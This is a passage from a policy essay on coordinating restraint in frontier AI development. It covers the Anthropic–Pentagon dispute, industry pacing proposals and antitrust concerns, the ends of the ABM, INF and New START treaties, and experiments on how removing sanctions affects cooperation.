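OpenAI's limits rest mainly on existing law and policy, which Congress or the department can change, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold whatever the law became. OpenAI still has some technical control, because it can refuse to build a tool or withdraw one that someone misuses. How effective that control is will depend on whether OpenAI would use it against its customer during a military operation.

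Suppose two developers each earn 2 from the department while both keep their limits. If one drops its limits, it loses 1 in reputation but takes over the other's work, so it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both drop them, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is repeated, both could keep their limits as long as the next contract counts at least half as much as the present one. But suppose the department also imposes a penalty of 1.5 on any developer that refuses its terms. Each then gets only 0.5 if both keep their limits, less than the 1 each gets if both drop them, so they no longer share an interest in keeping the limits. The supply-chain label had that kind of effect, whatever its legal merits.

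Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of defence contracts, though other agencies could use Claude.

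Neither court was asked to restore Anthropic's limits, and Judge Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. A complete victory would protect Anthropic from retaliation. The military would still use other companies' models on its own terms, because a limit set by one of several comparable suppliers restrains only that supplier. The November understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI addresses some of the same issues, but no text has been published.

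Amodei signed the accord in September despite the dispute, and told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggested that little remained to be done.

### Calls for a common pace

Several groups inside the industry have concluded that individual promises are not enough. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would help with a problem that companies' policies run into, which is that a company has little basis for matching its rivals if it cannot verify what they are doing.

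In September Amodei called for a slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the idea, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Endorsing a common slowdown requires little of a company until the others slow, so these statements are weak evidence of what any of the four would do. More concretely, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, and Altman told CNBC the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", as the Associated Press reported.

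Companies that agreed among themselves on a pace for AI development would risk violating antitrust law, which treats an agreement between competitors to restrict what they produce as a likely cartel. Plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI, according to Crowell & Moring, whose lawyers think that the regular meetings promised in the accord may raise the same concern. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported in September. His suspicion has a basis in economics, because if the leading developers all trained fewer models, each would save a great deal of money without losing customers to the others, which is how a cartel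 makes its profit, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from a sincere agreement to be careful.

Legislation avoids this difficulty because the government would set the limits, and competitors would not have to reach an agreement. American antitrust law also generally allows companies to lobby together for a statute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a statute for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He opposes a general pause. Through the evaluators, others could learn about a breach before a model is released, which neither the accord nor any company's own policy guarantees.

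Trump has shown no interest in limits on speed. On the day he signed the accord, he said he would "never stifle" AI. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shaping regulation to suit itself. Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to get rules that act as a "moat" against competitors.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes the same charge against the accord itself. Its signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluations and boards that oversee AI, so if Congress turned the accord into law, they would have written rules they already met. Smaller developers and those that release their models openly would have to build these from nothing. If doing so cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 10% for one earning $500 million.

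The size of that burden depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. The $500 million threshold in the state laws spares most small companies but not a medium-sized one that has just crossed it. The accord is also poorly suited to shutting out competitors, since any of them can ignore it. AI Central itself points out that the signatories had spent September demanding binding rules stricter than those they signed. The better evidence for capture is the accord's closing suggestion that it may "over time" make sense to turn the four layers into law.

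Part of Amodei's plan is harder to explain as self-protection. Outside testing and resident evaluators are fixed costs that favour large companies, as critics say. But the plan's waiting period could help rivals, since a 75-day wait would let a company 75 days behind catch up, unless its own model was also strong enough to trigger a wait. An incumbent might still gain if the wait applied to every company near the frontier and so kept them in their present order. The plan's effect on competition would therefore depend on how a statute defined "much stronger".

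Critics of regulatory capture and critics of self-policing both distrust rules that companies write for themselves, but they draw opposite conclusions. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, told the Associated Press that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risks. Sacks's objection would leave the voluntary accord as the main federal constraint. Experiments can test whether such promises also weaken public support for binding law.

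## What followed when nuclear arms control agreements ended

Arrangements on AI are too recent to show what rivals do after one ends, but nuclear arms control has a longer record. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear weapons in 1972. Since 2002, three treaties between Washington and Moscow have ended with no successor: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and New START. Comparing what each side built after a treaty ended with when it began that work helps show whether the loss of an arrangement causes rivalry or results from it.

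### Richardson's model of an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, published the best-known model of an arms race in 1939. In it, each side's stock of arms changes every year for three reasons. It grows in proportion to the rival's stock, at a rate *k*. It shrinks in proportion to the side's own stock, at a rate *a*, because weapons cost money and voters tire of paying for them. A constant push *g*, such as an old grievance, adds the same amount each year whatever the rival does. (The letters *a* and *g* meant other things in the Fudenberg and Koh model.) So

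yearly change = *k* × rival's arms − *a* × own arms + *g*.

If the two sides are alike and each holds *x*, each side's holding changes by (*k* − *a*)*x* + *g* a year. The change is zero at *x* = *g*/(*a* − *k*), provided *a* is larger than *k*. With *a* = 1, *k* = 0.8 and *g* = 1, both sides settle at 5. If *a* is 0.7 instead, each side's reaction to its rival is stronger than its own restraint, and they never settle. Starting from 5, each adds 1.5 in the first year and 1.65 in the second, and after ten years each holds about 29.

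In this model, an agreement raises *a*. Losing one that contributed 0.3 turns the settled rivalry into the runaway one. Losing one that contributed 0.1 lowers *a* to 0.9, and both sides climb slowly to 10 and stop. A year after the loss, each side would hold 6.5 in the runaway case and 5.5 in the other, so early figures are little help in telling which kind of race has begun. The cause cannot be identified from the final level either, because both sides also end up at 10 if the agreement stays in force but rivalry raises *k* from 0.8 to 0.9.

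Most nuclear treaties cap weapons at a set number instead of adding general restraint, which makes the effect of losing one easier to work out. If a treaty caps each side at 4 weapons and each would otherwise settle at 5, each adds 1 when the treaty ends. If the cap is 6, neither side's arsenal changes.

Richardson's arms race model has a weak empirical record. Richardson found that it closely fit the defence budgets of the two European alliances from 1909 to 1913, but five budgets give only four yearly changes. In many later studies of Cold War spending, a government's last budget predicted its next one better than its rival's budget did. *Arms Race Models and Econometric Applications* (2003), by Paul Dunne, Eftychia Nikolaidou and Ron Smith, found signs that India and Pakistan reacted to each other's spending, but little evidence that Greece and Turkey did. The model also assumes that governments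 don't look ahead. Richardson said it described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". It is more useful for distinguishing between possible explanations than for forecasting.

### The ABM Treaty, 1972 to 2002

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, on the reasoning that if one country could shoot missiles down, its rival would build more of them. From 1974 each side could defend only one site, with at most 100 interceptors. President George W. Bush wanted to protect the whole United States against a few missiles from a state such as North Korea. He gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

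Work on US missile interceptors began in the 1990s, and a 1999 law committed the country to a national missile defence. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it restricted this existing programme. It placed its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004 and now has 44, there and in California.

Russia's quickest response was to renounce START II, a 1993 treaty that had never taken effect and would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2010 it began deploying such a missile, the Yars. The table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 204 of them, with up to 612 warheads. START II would have banned them all, but the treaty was already in trouble before 2002 and might have failed anyway.

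In other respects Russia did less than it had threatened. The Soviet Union had said that an American exit from the ABM Treaty would be a reason to leave START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. Russia stayed in START I and negotiated another treaty, SORT, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The limit on deployed long-range warheads fell from 6,000 under START I to 2,200 under SORT and 1,550 under New START, though the three treaties counted warheads differently.

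Russia took much longer to respond with new kinds of weapon. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several designed to get past missile defences, which he described as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. One of them, the Avangard glider, entered service in 2019. Another, the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik, flew a claimed 14,000 kilometres in October 2025 but is probably still years from deployment, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Avangard grew out of a 1980s Soviet project, so the end of the treaty cannot have started its development, but it gave Russian leaders a reason to keep funding it.

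### The INF Treaty, 1987 to 2019

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or conventional. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991.

In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, which Russia denied. American intelligence later dated the start of the project to the mid-2000s, and Russia had the missile in service by 2017. The Trump administration cited the missile when it withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that debris found in Ukraine in early 2026 confirmed that Russia has fired the 9M729 there.

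The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of the previously banned range 16 days after the treaty ended. It then developed a launcher called Typhon, which fires missiles that the navy already had, and sent one to the Philippines in April 2024. Putin had meanwhile promised that Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until the United States did. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry declared that Russia no longer felt bound by this promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

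Russia had never stopped deploying the 9M729, which it maintains is legal, so this is less clearly a case of Richardson's *k*, with each deployment provoking the next, than it first appears. In November 2024, nine months before it dropped the moratorium, Russia also fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. American officials said that Russia had adapted it from the RS-26, a missile it first tested successfully in 2012. The moratorium had restrained Russia's public statements more than its missile programme. The treaty had a considerable effect on the United States, whose army had no missile of this kind while the treaty was in force and had one within a few years of its end.

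### New START, 2011 to 2026

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. It also limited each country to 800 launchers, whether or not they were in use, so that neither could keep a large reserve of empty launchers to fill quickly.

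Each side could make 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base the inspectors chose one missile and counted the re-entry vehicles on it, each of which holds one warhead. The hosts could cover the vehicles to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. The two sides also exchanged lists of the warheads on each missile, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before certain new missiles left the factory.

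#### How the treaty lost its checks and then its limits

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He argued that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States then did the same. Both governments said they would still keep to the limits.

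Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. After that, American analysts had to use satellites and other intelligence to judge whether Russia was staying within this very small margin. The State Department was highly confident that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale in 2024, but thought that it "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number". The detection lag for secret breaches had grown long for small violations but stayed short for large ones.

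New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits for one more year after the treaty expired, without verification, if the United States did too. Trump told a reporter that this sounded "like a good idea", but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called the same day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) cites an Axios report that negotiators in Abu Dhabi discussed an informal understanding to observe the limits for six months. A Kremlin spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said of such an understanding, "I know of no such agreement", according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

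Yeaw objected that New START limited only American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, leaving out both countries' shorter-range weapons and all of China's. Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, adds that Russia had already stopped carrying out the treaty. He argues in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026) that the United States had to choose between binding itself alone and starting afresh. China refuses to join talks on reductions because its arsenal is so much smaller. It had about 620 warheads in January 2026, compared with stockpiles of roughly 3,700 in the United States and 4,400 in Russia.

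China's absence from New START does not explain why the United States turned down another year of limits that Russia said it would keep, since letting the treaty lapse did not bind China either. The better argument for refusing was that the offer would have constrained little. In their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) note that without agreed definitions or inspections, each side could decide for itself what counted toward the limits. They would still have supported an understanding, because a number endorsed by both presidents would at least have given each military a reason to wait.

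#### How quickly the arsenals could grow

The United States and Russia took warheads off their missiles to meet New START's limits, and both kept many of them in storage. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how many each could put back.

| Where the extra warheads would go | United States | Russia | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks |
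| Submarines | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 | Many months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Up to several years |

The United States and Russia can increase their deployed warheads most quickly by loading bombers, which New START hardly restricted. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although some could carry 16 or more, because both countries normally keep bomber weapons in storage. Either could have loaded hundreds of weapons onto its bombers without breaking the limit. The treaty did restrict loading warheads onto missiles, but that takes months or years, so ten months without the treaty is too short a time to show how much its limits mattered.

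Each side can also make the slower changes without the other seeing them. Now that the treaty has ended, neither side reports how many warheads its submarines carry to sea. Jeffrey Lewis expects some American submarines to leave port with more than before.

#### What each side has done since February

On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. This resembles the grim trigger strategy in game theory, except that Russia can no longer verify whether the United States has exceeded the limits. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if the Americans began adding them. In May Russia carried out the first known successful flight of its Sarmat missile since 2022. The treaty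 did not prohibit new missiles, and Russia had originally planned to put the Sarmat into service in 2018.

Outside estimates cannot settle whether Russia is still under the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads. *Current status*, published by an independent project that tracks Russian forces, puts the number of warheads on Russian missiles at about 1,470 in January 2026. Kristensen and colleagues put it at about 1,600 in March, though they judge that Russia appears to remain below the treaty's limits. The two estimates differ by more than 100 warheads, which is more than either differs from the limit. While the treaty's data exchange worked, the official figure was published twice a year.

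The limit put less pressure on the United States. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) counts about 1,370 warheads on American missiles, with 300 more bombs and cruise missiles at bomber bases. In February the air force's Global Strike Command said it was ready to make all 76 B-52 bombers able to carry nuclear weapons again, according to Trud's *САЩ увеличават с 65% основния си флот от бомбардировачи с ядрено оръжие*. The country had removed that ability from 30 of them to meet the treaty's limits. The navy had closed four of the 24 missile tubes on each Ohio-class submarine for the same reason, and a 2025 law provided $62 million to begin reopening them. *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), an article by a naval officer, still gave 20 working tubes per boat in October.

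The United States has also begun to question a separate arrangement, the informal halt to nuclear tests. Yeaw accused China of a secret nuclear explosion in 2020, which China denies, and said the United States would not hold to a strict test ban if others did not. The alleged explosion dates from when New START was in force, so the treaty's end did not cause the dispute, but the dispute does show a government that has given up one restraint becoming more willing to give up another.

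Talks have gone slowly. On the day the treaty expired, the two countries agreed to restore regular contact between their senior commanders, which they had broken off in 2021. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov was still saying that negotiations on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026) reported that in October Peskov called the lack of any legal framework extremely dangerous and Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear weapons with Putin and Xi.

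### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, the first joint meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. They issued what they called a peace declaration. It repeats the Cold War statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It also covers United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials before international courts.

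The declaration does not limit any weapon or include a commitment to negotiate limits. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that it sets no deadline or format for the promised dialogue. The declaration also does not mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran. This omission matters because Russia has tied arms control to the war in Ukraine since 2023. The same Federation of American Scientists analysis quotes Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, as saying in February that talks on nuclear stability require far-reaching changes in overall American policy towards Russia.

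Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. The declaration is weaker than the offer that Washington had ignored a year earlier, which included numerical limits. China signed it, which is new after years of refusing to join three-way talks on reductions. However, a dialogue on risks does not require China to make cuts, and Xi's government has not said that it would accept any. Russia promised to keep to the old limits for one year, and Putin has said that he will decide in 2027 whether to continue.

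### Did rivalry end the treaties, or did their end feed the rivalry?

The dates on which work began allow a rough test. If losing a treaty caused the build-up, programmes should start after the treaty ended.

| Weapon or measure | Treaty in question | When work began | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American missile interceptors | ABM (ended 2002) | 1990s | Deployed from 2004 |
| Russian Avangard glider | ABM | 1980s | Deployed in 2019 |
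| Russian 9M729 cruise missile | INF (ended 2019) | Mid-2000s | In service by 2017 |
| Russian Oreshnik missile | INF | Tests of its forerunner by 2012 | Fired at Ukraine in 2024 |
| American Typhon launcher | INF | About 2020 | Sent to the Philippines in 2024 |
| Nuclear wiring for 30 more B-52s | New START (ended 2026) | Costed in 2024 | Air force ready in February 2026 |
| More tubes on American submarines | New START | Funded in 2025 | Still closed in October 2026 |

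In most rows, a government had decided what it wanted before the legal obstacle disappeared. Only the Typhon clearly came after its treaty ended, and even there Congress had funded research on a missile of the banned range in 2017. This fits the view that rivalry ends arrangements, as does the course of New START. The war in Ukraine stopped the exchange of data three years before the treaty's limits lapsed, and the growth of China's arsenal was Washington's main reason for not renewing them.

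The test is less decisive for New START because the treaty's end date had been known since 2021. By August 2024 the air force was estimating the cost of restoring nuclear weapons to the B-52s (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). The money for submarine tubes was for work after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty's expiry date. Preparations like these come before a treaty ends but happen because it is expected to end, just as the developers in the repeated game began to race once they doubted that their arrangement would survive.

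The ABM Treaty comes closest to being an agreement that ended for reasons unrelated to the rivalry. Relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly good in 2002, and Bush's main worry was North Korea. The number of deployed warheads kept falling for more than a decade, which suggests that losing a moderating arrangement does little immediate harm while the underlying rivalry is mild. In Richardson's terms, *k* was low enough that the two sides could manage with a smaller *a*. The harm came later, when relations soured with no agreed limit on defences in place and Russia had multiple-warhead missiles that START II would have banned. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the United States might now have to limit its planned space-based missile shield, the Golden Dome, to get concessions from China.

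The end of the INF Treaty is the best evidence that losing a treaty can worsen a rivalry. Russia had been cheating, but the United States had kept to the ban and introduced missiles of the banned range only after the treaty ended. Russia then cited those missiles as its reason for dropping its moratorium. A treaty that one side is breaking can still restrain the other. How useful that is depends on which side it restrains, and many American officials thought the treaty was worth less each year as China's missile force grew.

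Shortages of money and skill have slowed the United States and Russia about as much as any treaty. Kristensen and Korda report that the new American land-based Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost, and that Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends with the expiration*, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warned on the day New START expired that an American buildup would lead Russia to follow and China to speed up its own. So far, the countries have done more to prepare for an arms race than to engage in one.

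### What carries over to AI

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020, data exchanges stopped in 2023, and the treaty's limits ended in 2026. An AI arrangement could also lose its reporting first, while every party still claims to comply. Observers of the incident channel between the United States and China would learn more from whether the two sides use it than from whether it formally exists.

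Outsiders could also weaken an AI agreement, as China weakened the INF Treaty and New START. China belonged to neither treaty, but its growing arsenal made American restraint look riskier. Two leading AI powers that agreed to limit the pace of development would face the same pressure from a third.

Disputes over other issues can also disrupt arms control. Russia suspended New START over Ukraine, and China broke off nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. The AI dialogue, which began inside trade talks, is vulnerable in the same way.

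Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without learning how they worked. Nobody can count an AI model's abilities in that way, and a company can copy a finished model in minutes and store it anywhere. The nearest equivalent to a launcher is a large data centre, which satellites can find. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal to verify future nuclear limits largely from space, since neither side is likely to admit inspectors soon. That could work for silos, bombers and submarines. A photograph of a data centre shows roughly how much computing it could do, but not whether it is training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. An AI agreement would therefore need something like the chip-based checks that Aarne and Petrie examine.

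AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. Warheads belong to states, so a president who agrees to a limit commands the people who have to keep to it. Private companies own most frontier AI models, and a government has to bind those companies through laws or contracts, which courts, elections and lobbying can undo. The companies also build to serve customers, and in Richardson's model this demand adds to *g*, the push to build that exists without any rival. With *a* at 1 and *k* at 0.8, raising *g* from 1 to 3 lifts the settled level from 5 to 15. To bring it back to 5 by easing the rivalry alone, the two sides would have to halve *k* to 0.4.

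Restraining AI also means giving up civilian benefits. A government that holds back AI loses medicines, software and tax revenue along with the danger, whereas one that gives up warheads saves money and loses nothing its citizens use. Nuclear powers also reach a point where more warheads add little, because either side could already destroy the other after absorbing an attack, but AI has no obvious equivalent.

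The last large difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how fast they change. Replacing a missile takes a decade or two, and adding warheads to a submarine fleet takes many months, so governments that lose a nuclear treaty have time to negotiate another before their arsenals change much. A frontier developer can train and release a stronger model in less time than has passed since New START expired.

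## Experiments on introducing, replacing and removing a rule

When the nuclear treaties ended, wars, new weapons and changes of government were also affecting what each side built, so the effect of losing the treaties is hard to isolate. In an experiment, a researcher can remove a rule while leaving everything else unchanged, and compare people who lost the rule with people who never had it. But the participants are usually students or members of the public playing for small sums.

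Most of these experiments use a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Each player receives tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among the players. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping the tokens.

### When people can choose the stricter group

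In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (2006), the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 people choose between two sets of rules. The players were in seven groups of 12, and at the start of each of 30 rounds every player joined either a community with sanctions or one without. Each player received 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and each community multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and shared the result among them. Players then received another 20 tokens. In the community with sanctions, they could see what the others had contributed and spend tokens on rewarding or punishing them. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

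Sanctions slowly displaced the arrangement without them. In the first round, 37% of participants chose sanctions, and they earned less than the others (39 tokens against 44) because punishment used up tokens for both the punisher and the punished. In the last round, 93% chose sanctions. They contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51, while the few who chose no sanctions contributed 3.2 and earned 42.

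In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment between October 2019 and July 2021 with 1,008 people at seven European laboratories. They decided in advance to count a replication as successful if, in the last round, at least 75% of players and a majority in most groups chose sanctions, and players who chose sanctions contributed and earned more than the rest. Five laboratories met every criterion, but Oxford and Warsaw did not.

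| Laboratory | Chose sanctions in round 1 | Chose sanctions in round 30 | Final contribution with sanctions | Final contribution without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 37% | 93% | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 19.8 | 2.0 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 10.7 | 1.3 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 18.0 | 2.4 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 14.4 | 2.2 |

In Oxford, the community with sanctions hardly grew, and its members earned only about one token more than outsiders. Lo Iacono and colleagues caution against applying the result outside Europe and note that nobody knows how much punishment can cost before people stop choosing it.

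These results seem to contradict the earlier ten-country example, in which a lax forum drew members away from a strict coalition. The two cases differ in who benefits from members' restraint. Suppose 11 players contribute all their tokens and one stays outside and contributes nothing. Under the experiment's rules, each member ends the round with 52 tokens and the outsider with 40. If all 12 shared the pool, each member would have about 49 and the outsider about 69.

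A strict agreement on AI could therefore attract members with benefits it can withhold from others, such as chips, market access or shared test results, but not with safety alone. The players could also change community freely every round, whereas a government usually cannot leave a treaty so easily, which may make governments slower to try a strict rule than the players were.

### Fines for late parents

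The best-known experiment on removing a rule took place in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents were late, a teacher had to wait with their children. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late arrivals for four weeks and then introduced a fine at six centres chosen at random. Parents who came ten or more minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child (about $2.70 at the time). The researchers removed the fine 12 weeks later and kept counting for another four weeks. The averages below are calculated from their figures for each centre.

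| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini explain this by what the parents learned. The contract gave a closing time but no consequence for missing it, so a parent who was often late could not rule out something serious, such as losing the child's place. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and when it ended, parents still had no reason to expect anything worse. Another explanation is that the fine turned a favour from the teachers into a service that parents could buy for less than a babysitter earned in an hour. On this account, parents stopped feeling guilty about being late and did not start again when the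 fine ended.

The experiment involved only ten centres and followed them for four weeks after the fine was removed. Online surveys that described the same situation did not reproduce the result. Respondents said they would be late less often under a fine and returned to their original answers once it was gone. However, people may overstate how punctual they would be under an imaginary fine. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a very large fine to reduce lateness.

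Some penalties for AI developers are small enough to act as a price. The fine for parents in Haifa was about 0.18% of an average Israeli monthly salary. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about 0.02% of one month's revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, is 36% of a month's revenue. The comparison with the parents holds only if a company expects nothing worse than the fine. A developer also has to consider lawsuits, lost customers and, in Europe, the loss of access to the market.

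### How a sanction can replace trust

A sanction may also change what people believe about one another. In *Undermining trust and cooperation*, Mulder and colleagues (2006) ran three experiments in which some participants faced a sanction on selfish choices that was later removed, while others never faced one. Those who had faced the sanction trusted the other members of their group less. Where trust had been high to begin with, they also cooperated less.

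The proposed cause is that a penalty changes how people interpret one another's cooperation. People take cooperation as a sign of goodwill when there is no penalty, but when there is one they assume that others are cooperating to avoid it, so they see no reason to expect further cooperation once it is removed. Economists and psychologists call this effect crowding out. In a related experiment, reported in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005) found that having a sanction made people more pessimistic about managing without it, and concluded that introducing one may be hard to reverse.

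In the stag hunt, this could restart a race. Suppose two developers each think the other is 50% likely to pace, which is above the threshold of one third, so both pace. A law with penalties then makes pacing certain, and each comes to attribute the other's restraint to the law. If the law ends and each now thinks the other is 30% likely to pace, pacing is worth 1.5 points and racing 1.6. Both race, although the payoffs are the same as before the law.

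#### Does cooperation fall below its original level?

It is less clear whether this happens to behaviour as well as to trust. Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) found that after groups lost a system of rewards and punishments, their cooperation fell below that of groups that had never had one. A moral appeal to cooperate had worked as well as the sanctions, and its effect was more likely to last.

Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) looked for the same effect with punishment alone. They had 200 Japanese students play ten rounds in groups of four, giving each student 20 points per round. For the first five rounds, half the groups had a rule that took 12 points from anyone who contributed fewer than 10.

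| Average contribution out of 20 | Rounds 1 to 5 | Rounds 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment in the first five rounds only | 14.1 | 7.7 |
| No punishment in any round | 8.5 | 5.7 |

Contributions fell by almost half when the punishment ended but stayed slightly above those of students who had never faced it, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier experiment by Mizuno and Shimizu, in which students first played five rounds without punishment, also found no lasting damage. Perhaps crowding out appears only where people cooperate readily without a rule. Groups without sanctions contributed half of their points in the experiment by Chen, Pillutla and Yao, but only 28% in the later rounds in Japan. Alternatively, punishment may teach people that selfishness is wrong, which would offset the loss of trust.

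A fall in restraint after an AI rule ends would therefore not show that the rule had done harm. To judge that, governments would need to know how the parties would have behaved if they had never had the rule, which they cannot observe. The results also suggest that crowding out matters most where the parties already trust each other. The United States and China have little mutual trust, so a treaty with penalties would probably not reduce it much. Companies that already share safety methods voluntarily may have more trust to lose.

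A weakly enforced rule can do worse than no rule if it replaces discussion. In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (2000), Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis asked villagers in rural Colombia to decide how much firewood to gather, knowing that this harmed the local water. Those who could talk to each other made better choices for the group, while those who faced an official quota with occasional inspections tended to become more selfish. Because the villagers came from communities that depend on such resources, they are a better guide than students to how people manage a shared danger, though a village is much smaller than an industry.

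#### What people hear when a rule ends

Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions*, tested whether the way a sanction's removal is announced affects cooperation. In five online studies, 2,823 American participants played one round with a sanction and a second without it. Before the second round, some read that the researchers had removed the sanction because "We trust that most people invest sufficiently". In most of the studies, others read that the researchers did not trust people to do so. A third group got no explanation.

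Across the main studies, the message of trust kept contributions about 25% higher than no explanation did. Contributions were about as low with no explanation as with an open statement of distrust. In one study, contributions after the message of trust were not measurably different from those in groups that still had the sanction. The message's advantage over a statement of distrust lasted for another round.

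However, the experiment's conditions favoured the message. Players met new strangers each round and learned the results only at the end, so nobody could discover that the trust was misplaced. In an AI race, developers would discover this when a rival released its next model. The experiment may still be a useful guide to the first weeks after a rule ends, when each side is guessing what the other will do. The Anthropic executive who explained the company's weaker policy by saying that competitors were "blazing ahead" gave rivals something closer to the message of distrust.

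### Promises that reduce support for a law

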